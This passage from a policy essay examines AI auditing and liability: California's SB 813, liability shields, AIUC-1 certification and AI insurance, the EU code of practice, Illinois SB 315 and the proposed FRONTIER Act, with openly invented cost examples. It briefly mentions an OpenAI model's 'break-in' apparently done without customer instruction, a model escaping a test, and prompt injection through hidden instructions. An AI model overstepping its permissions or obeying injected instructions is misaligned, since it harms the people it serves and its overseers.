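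That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a refined bill would change the type of legal protection on offer, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. The version of 5 January 2026 offered no such protection. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes this version without explaining why the protection was removed. The most likely reason is that it had met opposition. The Judiciary Committee had criticised it at length, and a coalition of consumer and children's groups had asked McNerney to remove it. Later changes in who supported and opposed the bill are consistent with this explanation. By July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers and the Children's Advocacy Institute were no longer listed as opponents, and several safety, privacy and children's groups supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's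 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But the bill had also changed in other ways, which may have influenced these groups.

TechNet remained opposed to the bill, complaining in January that it "lacks clear incentives". The criticism was fair, because the scheme was voluntary and had just lost its main incentive.

The Assembly passed the final text on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed a separate Californian regime when national and international standards were still developing. The law does not oblige any developer to do anything, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting it. The company also called for mandatory national requirements.

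### What can a developer still gain?

The enacted law creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The law sets no deadline for designating the first one.

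A developer may pay an IVO market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must also be free of the developer's control and report every year on its methods and funding. These rules fill some of the gaps in the White House accord.

But the law does not create a certificate. Earlier versions required IVOs to certify systems that met their standards and decertify those that no longer did. Under the July version, the commission would have published two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Amendments in August removed both levels and the commission. California will therefore accredit the assessors without setting a standard that developers must meet.

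The remaining legal benefit is the clause about evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This probably adds little because, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out in 2025, courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. An audit may also hurt the developer if it found a fault that the developer didn't fix.

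Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* expects verified companies to earn a "gold standard" seal that makes their products more trusted. It treats protection from lawsuits as an extra that a state could add. A seal could be worth having if large customers asked for it, but the law requires the agency to state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

California is itself a large customer. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the state has tightened its oversight of AI vendors that want state contracts, and that its agencies now have access to Anthropic's Claude. SB 813 doesn't link contracts to an IVO's assessment. If the state linked them, developers would have a clearer reason to take part than the evidence clause gives them.

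A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with Californian law. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Other states have been cautious. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) ordered a study of whether IVOs would be feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Ohio has considered an IVO bill, HB 628, and Connecticut's SB 5 contains a pilot programme.

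### What is a liability shield worth?

A shield is worth the payments and legal costs that it saves the developer. In the earlier comparison of costs and benefits, this is the liability avoided (L):

L = n × [(p₀ − p₁) × D + (k₀ − k₁)]

Here n is the number of lawsuits a year that the shield covers. The developer's chance of having to pay in each one is p₀ without the shield and p₁ with it, and D is the average payment. The cost of fighting each case is k₀ without the shield and k₁ with it. Settlements count as payments, but insured damages again do not.

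All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer expects ten such suits a year, pays an average of $50 million when it loses or settles, and spends $2 million per suit on legal costs. A full shield cuts the chance of paying by 90 per cent, and it cuts legal costs to $500,000 per suit because courts dismiss most cases early. A presumption of reasonable care cuts the chance of paying by 30 per cent, and the enacted evidence clause cuts it by 5 per cent, but neither reduces legal costs.

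| Legal protection | Yearly value if developers pay in 30% of suits | Yearly value if they pay in 2% of suits |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield | $150 million | $24 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $45 million | $3 million |
| Evidence clause | $7.5 million | $0.5 million |

Even a full shield attracts few developers if courts would award little anyway, and most of its value then comes from lower litigation costs. In the first example of this kind, certification would cost the firm $201 million and bring it an expected $140 million in benefits other than avoided liability, so the firm would need a shield worth at least $61 million to stay certified. The shield is worth that much only if it is full and the courts are strict.

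Ball suggests replacing the full liability shield with a weaker protection, a presumption that covers all tort claims. He expects that some companies would then decline to join.

A state shield is also worth less than a national one. If only one in eight of the suits fell under California law, the $150 million would shrink to about $19 million. This is one reason Ball would prefer a federal law.

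The formula can understate a shield's value to a cautious company, which might pay more than the average saving to avoid one ruinous verdict. It can also overstate that value, because bankruptcy law already protects a developer with $2 billion in assets from much of a $50 billion bill for damages from a catastrophe.

### Liability in 2026

California's Civil Code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. An injured person can therefore sue a developer for negligence without any special AI law. The hard cases involve a customer who misused the model. The developer will blame the customer, and the court will have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse.

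Ball worries that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, which would make developers liable for nearly everything. A court could just as easily decide that a criminal's choice is not the developer's fault. Ball notes that most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so precedents accumulate slowly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The outcomes in both columns of the table therefore remain plausible.

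New statutes have made some claims easier to bring. California's SB 243, from 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. AB 316, enacted the same year, stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a victim could cite a failure to follow it as evidence of negligence.

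Ball's shield would not block many of these claims, because they rest on a statute or on the product's own behaviour. It might not protect OpenAI from the class action over its model's break-in either, because the harm did not come from misuse if the model acted without a customer's instruction. If more damage comes from models acting on their own, the shield will cover fewer lawsuits and give developers less reason to join.

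### Injured people lose their claims

The Judiciary Committee objected that immunity forces victims to bear losses they did not cause. Under Ball's plan, victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be untraceable or have no money.

Defenders of a liability shield can reply that lawsuits compensate people badly. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, while most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which largely replaces lawsuits, about 85 per cent reaches victims. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball's plan does not include one, so victims who cannot sue could get nothing, which is worse than getting half.

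As a compromise, he suggests limiting the shield to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage. Above that level, developers would have either the weaker presumption or no protection. A court could not decide whether the shield applied until someone had estimated the damage, and victims of smaller incidents would still lose their claims.

### Certifiers compete on leniency

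The Judiciary Committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. Ball's answer is collective revocation, but this looks too weak when meeting a certifier's demands is expensive. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer a $200 million delay. The developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that another client's model will cause a major harm, and a 50 per cent chance that the commission would then revoke the certifier's licence. If the liability shield is worth $150 million, the developer's expected loss is $3.75 million (0.05 × 0.5 × $150 million), far less than the $200 million saving, so it would choose the lenient certifier. The loss could be even smaller, because the developer could apply to another certifier after the revocation.

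The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's authority. There are so few frontier developers that one revocation could remove liability protection from half the industry. As more developers joined a lenient certifier, its clients would become less likely to lose their protection, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

A legislature could instead make certifiers post capital that they would forfeit after serious negligence. Suppose a careless audit saves a certifier $1 million but carries a 2 per cent chance that it will lose its licence. If the certifier expects $20 million in future profits, its expected loss is only $400,000, so it gains by being careless. If it had also posted $40 million, its expected loss would be $1.2 million, and it would do the audit properly. The forfeited money could also help compensate victims. But few nonprofits or new firms could raise $40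 million, so the requirement would reduce the competition that Ball wants.

### A shield can make developers less careful

A certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. The Judiciary Committee also thought that companies using a certified model might avoid looking for dangers, so that nobody could later accuse them of intentional harm. Ball's annual audits, revocation and the exception for gross negligence reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a certifier can't anticipate every danger and ordinary carelessness would go unpunished.

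The design of the shield greatly affects how much a developer saves by adding a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and that without the shield the developer would have to pay for all the harm. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the developer in expected damages.

| Legal protection | If the accident would cost $40 million | If it would cost $1 billion |
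|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $10 million |
| Full shield | $0 | $0 |
| Shield only below $500 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Damages capped at $50 million | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Ball's threshold keeps the incentive to prevent disasters but removes it for smaller accidents. A cap on damages largely keeps the incentive to prevent smaller accidents but weakens it for disasters, and victims of the $1 billion accident would recover only a twentieth of their losses. The threshold is less effective than it appears for a developer with few assets, which could not pay $1 billion anyway.

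Compulsory insurance would help with that last problem. The insurer would have money to pay victims and would want to examine the developer's safeguards before setting a price, perhaps favouring clients with strict certifiers. A legislature could combine compulsory insurance with a damages cap, as the oil pollution treaties do. But insurance is of little use alongside a full shield, because an insurer has no reason to inspect a developer for harms that neither of them would have to pay for. To get insurers to check developers, a legislature would have to leave developers liable for a substantial part of the damage, which would also make the shield less attractive to them.

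## AI insurers, business customers and the AIUC-1 certificate

At least one AI certificate already helps companies get insurance. In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or answering customers' calls. AIUC also arranges liability insurance for companies whose agents pass.

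Rune Kvist, who leads AIUC, used to work at Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC's $15 million first funding round, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Kvist compared AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars. The comparison is flattering, because American car insurers pay for their own crash tests, whereas companies that sell AI agents pay to have them certified.

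### What AIUC-1 tests

Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that AIUC developed the standard with input from Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Many concern faults specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

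The vendor picks an AIUC-approved auditor, who reviews the vendor's policies and records once a year, while AIUC tests the agent at least every three months. Frequent tests suit a product that may change several times between audits. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too.

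Zeltser also points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to submit. A vendor can meet some requirements in the safety and society areas with documents alone. These areas probably matter most to people who are not the vendor's customers.

The known certificate holders sell AI agents to businesses. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for audit firms, announced its certificate in May. Lovable, whose agent writes software, followed in August, and BlackLine, which makes accounting software, joined them in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). None is a frontier developer, and no frontier developer appears to hold the certificate for its models.

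An AIUC-1 certificate would cover little of what makes frontier models dangerous. It applies to "a specific AI system or product", according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*. OpenAI could certify a customer service agent without letting anyone examine its unreleased models or its defences against theft.

The certificate may still influence frontier developers indirectly, because vendors often build agents on models they buy from these developers. If an agent keeps failing tests because its model obeys hidden instructions, the vendor can switch to another model. This gives developers a commercial reason to fix that fault, but not to guard their model weights, because stolen weights would not change the agent's test results.

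### The insurance and who pays claims

AIUC's insurance covers vendors and their customers if an agent fails, and safer agents get better terms, according to Insurance Journal (2025). AIUC has said its policies pay up to $50 million. Stan describes certification and insurance as coming together, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes insurance as a separate, optional purchase after certification. Mindgard's description fits ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents, whose certificate "enabled" a policy it announced in February 2026, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

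AIUC is reportedly not a licensed insurer. Mindgard explains that AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and keeps a commission, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. The media have named Beazley as one such insurer.

This arrangement weakens AIUC's defence against a charge of conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares it with the credit-rating agencies that inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. But suppose AIUC certifies a careless vendor and sells it a policy for $200,000, of which AIUC keeps $40,000. If expected claims are $500,000, the insurer can expect to lose $340,000, while AIUC still earns its commission. AIUC would suffer later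 if insurers stopped working with it, so it has a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than it would have if it paid the claims itself.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with a more established organisation, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report on how well a company protects its systems and data. The two organisations now offer a SOC 2 examination, which covers a company's general controls, together with AIUC-1 certification, which covers its AI agent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

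Desai calls the joint offering a promising step, though her firm, Schellman, was the first auditor AIUC authorised and earns fees from such work. Accountants have long-standing rules on independence, but AIUC-1 has had no outside accreditor like those behind other standards.

### Exclusions and new insurers in 2026

Older liability policies often did not mention AI, so a business might have been covered for an AI accident without answering any questions about its safeguards. Insurers are now adding AI exclusions when customers renew. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly, so that companies know whether they are covered. An exclusion creates demand for specialist cover, and specialist insurers can then require safeguards. But it can also leave a company with no insurance and no insurer checking its safeguards.

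Several specialists have entered the market. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes Armilla as the first firm in the Lloyd's insurance market to deal only in AI liability. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per incident in January 2026, the month a competitor, Testudo, began selling cover. In March, HSB, owned by the German reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small American businesses.

Prices are hard to establish. agentinsured.eu, an anonymous site about AI insurance, puts the yearly premium for $5 million of cover at $15,000 to $45,000. It also says insurers process applications faster if an outsider has checked the company against any of several frameworks, including AIUC-1. If this is right, AIUC-1 makes insurance easier to get, but most insurers do not require it. Ship insurers, by contrast, often name the classification societies they accept.

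At the higher of those prices, $50 million of cover would cost $450,000 a year, or probably less, since each extra million usually costs less than the one before. A certificate that halved the premium would save at most $225,000 a year. That might pay for a modest audit of a vendor's agent, but a frontier developer would not accept a $200 million delay to save that amount.

### How frontier developers cover their losses

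Frontier developers need far more cover than these insurers sell. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was "significantly lower", according to PYMNTS, but the sources agreed that it fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund. It could draw on roughly $60 billion of investor money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

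A captive insurer can help a company organise its reserves and perhaps buy reinsurance. But if the parent company provides all the money, no outsider has a financial reason to inspect the models. OpenAI could order its captive to demand a safety audit, but it could also order the audit directly.

Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion and paid part of that from its own money. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement shows that the company can pay a large claim, but a copyright case is not evidence that it has prepared for an accident.

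In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of a shortage. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave better evidence when he told the Financial Times that the market did not have "enough capacity" for model providers, although Aon earns money by finding such cover.

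Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The copyright settlement equals about 1 per cent of the remaining money, and a $50 million AIUC policy about 0.04 per cent. However, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so using all of its cash to pay victims would disrupt its business.

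### When a developer would rather not insure

Insurers charge more than they expect to pay in claims, to cover their costs and make a profit. A company that can easily absorb a loss therefore saves money on average by not insuring against it, and also avoids the insurer's inspections and conditions. Like the uninsured Cunard line, it still has good reason to prevent accidents if it would have to pay for all the harm.

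But an uninsured developer relies on its own estimate of the danger. If it wrongly believes its model can't escape from a test, it will spend too little on containment, and it has no insurer to charge a higher premium for the added risk.

The incentives change when an accident could cost more than the company has. The table uses invented figures for a developer that has $100 billion in assets and would be legally liable for all the harm.

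| Harm from the accident | Chance each year | Developer's expected cost without insurance | Premium that would just cover expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $500 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | $500 million |

In the third case, the developer would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, and the victims would bear the other $400 billion. Full insurance would cost the developer $400 million a year more than it would expect to pay without insurance. A developer that cared only about profit would refuse such a policy even if an insurer offered it.

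For the same reason, the developer would spend too little on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million a year and halves the chance of the $500 billion accident. It prevents $250 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $50 million, so the developer doesn't adopt it. If the law made the developer buy full cover, and the insurer based the premium on the risk, the safeguard would cut the premium by $250 million a year and the developer would adopt it. Managers who badly want their company to survive might adopt it anyway.

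Developers may find it harder to do without directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives when shareholders sue them personally. Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for this cover are rising. Executives can't absorb such claims as easily as the company can, so an insurer that asked for an outside safety audit might have some influence over them. But the insurer would mainly care about losses to shareholders, and many harms to the public would never lead to a shareholder lawsuit.

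### What business customers ask for

Customers can make an audit almost unavoidable without help from insurers or the law, as SOC 2 shows. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's published criteria. The AICPA was consulting on changes to those criteria in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). No general law requires a SOC 2 report, but large companies often ask for one before they trust a software supplier with their data. A supplier without one may have to answer long questionnaires or lose the sale.

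Business customers have their own reasons to want a security report from a supplier. If a payroll supplier leaks its clients' records, the clients have to explain the leak to their staff. A report also lets a purchasing department approve a supplier without testing its security.

If buyers check only that a SOC 2 report exists, suppliers will look for the quickest and cheapest auditor. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility, and expects the same pressure on AIUC-1. SOC 2 therefore supports only half the case for relying on customers, because buyers can get suppliers to hire an auditor without making sure the auditor is strict.

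Demand for AI certificates is at an earlier stage. Stan reports that Lovable aimed its certificate at corporate purchasing teams. Zeltser thinks buyer requests would be the clearest reason to get a certificate, but he also suggests reasons to get one without them, which implies that vendors can't yet count on buyers asking.

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026. About 55 per cent named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53 per cent named privacy and security. These answers suggest that buyers would want a certificate to cover mostly harm to themselves, but they do not show how many companies ask for one.

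Customers also have less power over frontier developers than over the companies that sell agents. A bank can choose among many accounting agents, but only a few developers offer the most capable models. If all of them refused certification, the bank would have to accept a weaker model or stop asking for a certificate. But if one agreed, the bank could threaten to move its business there, and the others might agree too.

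A developer can also reassure customers without a certificate by promising to pay their losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. A customer with such a promise from a company that has $131 billion may see little need to ask about insurance or an audit.

Governments are more promising customers because they are responsible for harm to the public as well as harm to themselves. Brundage and colleagues want governments to buy from frontier developers only if the developers have explicit insurance for AI risks, in addition to the audits their paper recommends. This is still a proposal, and California's SB 813 does not tie state contracts to an audit.

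### Would compulsory insurance work?

Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, which would gain customers if governments adopted the paper's insurance proposal. The purchasing rule would be easier to introduce than a general duty to insure, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to governments. A law could instead require every frontier developer to carry insurance, much as the oil pollution treaties do for tankers.

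Insurers would struggle to price cover because, as EconoFact points out, they lack reliable data on past AI incidents from which to predict losses. Even good records might soon be of little use, because the accident rate for last year's models is a poor guide to the risks of models with new abilities. Insurers could rely on expert judgement and add a large margin for error, but a careful developer would then pay for the insurers' ignorance as well as its own risk. Compulsory cover could gradually ease the problem if insurers required developers to report accidents and shared what they learned.

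Another objection is that many losses could happen at once. Stan mentions four attacks on AI agents in a single month that exploited the same underlying flaw. If an insurer covered 200 agents for $5 million each, and each agent had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a full claim, the insurer would pay $10 million a year on average, but the reserve it needs would depend on whether the agents fail together.

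| How the agents fail | Reserve needed | Yearly return to investors at 8% | Premiums needed, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | $50 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| All at once, through a shared model | $1 billion | $80 million | $90 million |

If the agents fail separately, $50 million is almost always enough, because it covers ten claims a year and the insurer expects two. If they all depend on one model and fail together, the insurer needs $1 billion to be sure it can pay every claim. Premiums then have to be more than six times as high, even though the average loss is the same. An insurer could reduce this risk by covering agents that use different models, but there are few frontier developers to choose from.

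A legislature would also have to decide how much cover to require. If it required $100 billion, no insurer could provide it, and the law would in effect ban frontier development unless the government became the insurer. Taxpayers would then bear the risk, and officials would have to judge how much to charge each developer.

If the law required only $300 million of cover, the private market might supply it, but insurers would have limited reason to inspect. If there were a 1 per cent yearly chance of a claim for the full amount, and a thorough audit halved that chance, the audit would save the insurer an average of $1.5 million a year in claims. The insurer might then pay for an audit at the second of the four assurance levels, which costs $1 million or more, but it would not pay several million dollars a year for the third. A modest requirement could therefore bring regular outside checks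 to companies that now avoid them, but not the most thorough ones.

### A mutual insurer owned by developers

Frontier developers could also insure one another, as shipowners do through P&I clubs. If six developers each promised $10 billion, victims could draw on up to $60 billion, far more than the cover that OpenAI reportedly bought. The developers would have a reason to check one another, as club members do. They would be reluctant to show their models to competitors, but they could hire independent inspectors who reported only the results. As in the clubs, each member would also pay less for its own accidents. A developer that caused $60 billion of damage would pay only $10 billion.

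A P&I club spreads claims among many shipowners, whose ships rarely sink at the same time. But six developers that use similar methods could all have the same fault. One accident might also leave all six short of money if customers and investors abandoned the whole industry.

Careful developers might not stay in the mutual either. Suppose two members each expect to cause $50 million of losses a year and the other four expect to cause $200 million each. If all six pay the same, each pays $150 million a year. The two careful members would then each expect to save $100 million a year by leaving, and the other four would have to pay $200 million each. The mutual could prevent this by charging riskier members more, but the members would have to agree on how to measure one another's safety. A developer that disliked its score could still leave and cover its own losses, unless the law required it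 to have cover.

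## Market access under European, Illinois and proposed federal law

A developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents and popular enough to ignore customers who ask for a certificate must still obey the law wherever it sells its models. The European Union and Illinois have each passed a law that makes some form of assessment hard to refuse. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further.

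### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce the large-scale ("systemic") risks their models create. A company that sells such a model in the EU cannot opt out of these duties, but it can choose how to show that it meets them.

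The easiest way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act is to sign and follow a code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, according to Reuters (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this gives signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

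That chapter calls for qualified, independent evaluators to assess these companies' models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The exception for a failed search could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the work. The code doesn't set up a body to license evaluators, and signatories don't get a certificate.

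About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. No Chinese company was on the list, according to TechInformed. An older copy of the European Commission's list has 28 names and a later one has 21. The Commission gives no reason for the change, but none of the eight companies missing from the later list is a frontier developer. Of the six companies that later signed the White House accord, only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the whole code. Nvidia is not on the list.

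Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that it created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. If Kaplan was right about the scope, Meta had a fair reason to refuse, since a company should not have to promise more than the law requires. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign knows less about what the Commission will accept.

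xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta must do this for all its duties. It could, for example, write its own risk framework, hire its own evaluators and give the Commission the results, and the Commission would decide whether they were good enough. Ships have a similar alternative to class under the main safety convention. Refusing the code, then, is not the same as opting out of the law. xAI's choice also suggests that the safety chapter was not what put it off.

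### What the EU can do to a company that refuses

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and penalise these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The closest equivalent in AI law to banning a ship from port is the Commission's power under the Act to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

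So far the AI Office prefers talks to formal enforcement. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step and would use its formal powers if they failed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a Commission official describing the aim as "constructive dialogue". The office held such talks for a year before its powers began, and a European Commission FAQ says most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are following it.

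When the code came out, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). There is no public sign yet that the AI Office has treated Meta or xAI more harshly than the signatories, although outsiders would find it hard to see a difference in the dialogues themselves. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with xAI's Grok appeared there. But it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so the case is not evidence that xAI was penalized for signing only one chapter.

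Companies and foreign governments can also try to soften compulsory rules. Kaplan cited the "Stop the Clock" petition, which 40 large businesses had signed, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join the code. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

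### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the law otherwise closely follows those of California and New York. All three laws require developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. The audit rule covers "large frontier developers", a term that California and New York limit to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

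From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has followed its own framework, recommends improvements, and examines whether the staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor must be independent, have suitable experience, and have access to all necessary materials, although the company can impose security and confidentiality rules. Developer X's two-page report on its flagship chatbot would satisfy the White House accord but would probably not meet these requirements.

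A vague framework is easy for a company to comply with. The company also decides what to remove from the report before publishing it, on grounds such as trade secrets or security, though it must describe and justify what it removes. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. If an auditor found that a company's defences against theft had failed, the company could cite security to withhold the details from the state's attorney general.

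A developer can't escape Illinois's SB 315 by moving its headquarters. The law sets no minimum level of activity in the state, and it forbids companies to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly there without registering and paying a fee. A company that wanted to avoid the audit would have to block its Illinois users. If Illinois supplied 1 per cent of a developer's $10 billion yearly profit, blocking the state would cost $100 million a year, far more than a $2 million audit.

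New York may follow with A11636, a bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July. It would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the company had complied with the framework, whether it had removed too much from its published documents, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, and state officials could read the full report on request. These rules would close the gap in the Illinois law. The bill went to a committee and has not become law.

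### Two kinds of check under the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 813 creates independent verification organizations (IVOs) but lets developers ignore them. The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to hire one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill sorts developers by size (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

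| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum, but has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The same audit, plus an IVO that judges whether its safety practices are adequate |

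The compliance auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial stake in the company, but it doesn't need a licence. An IVO must get a licence by showing the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough.

The IVO can see the developer's unredacted records and systems and can question its staff. It also examines models the developer uses only in-house. At least every six months it sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad result. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any faults, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

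The Secretary could then suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and that the Secretary could renew a final order only after finding again that the danger existed. A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

Except in such an emergency, the bill as written requires developers to be assessed but not to pass. It penalises a developer that refuses to hire an IVO, denies the IVO access or lies about its response to the IVO's recommendations, but not one that openly rejects them. Later regulations could require some corrections.

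The standard for passing is also loose. An IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion could pass despite a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. The developer would keep much of the benefit, while other people would bear most of the risk. Because benefits are hard to predict, a developer could look for an IVO with optimistic forecasts.

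Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive, but the same preferences would also favour a lenient one. The bill would therefore require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This is better targeted than Ball's collective revocation, which would also punish the certifier's other clients. But the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence but would not have to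 pay damages, which has usually been the position of classification societies too.

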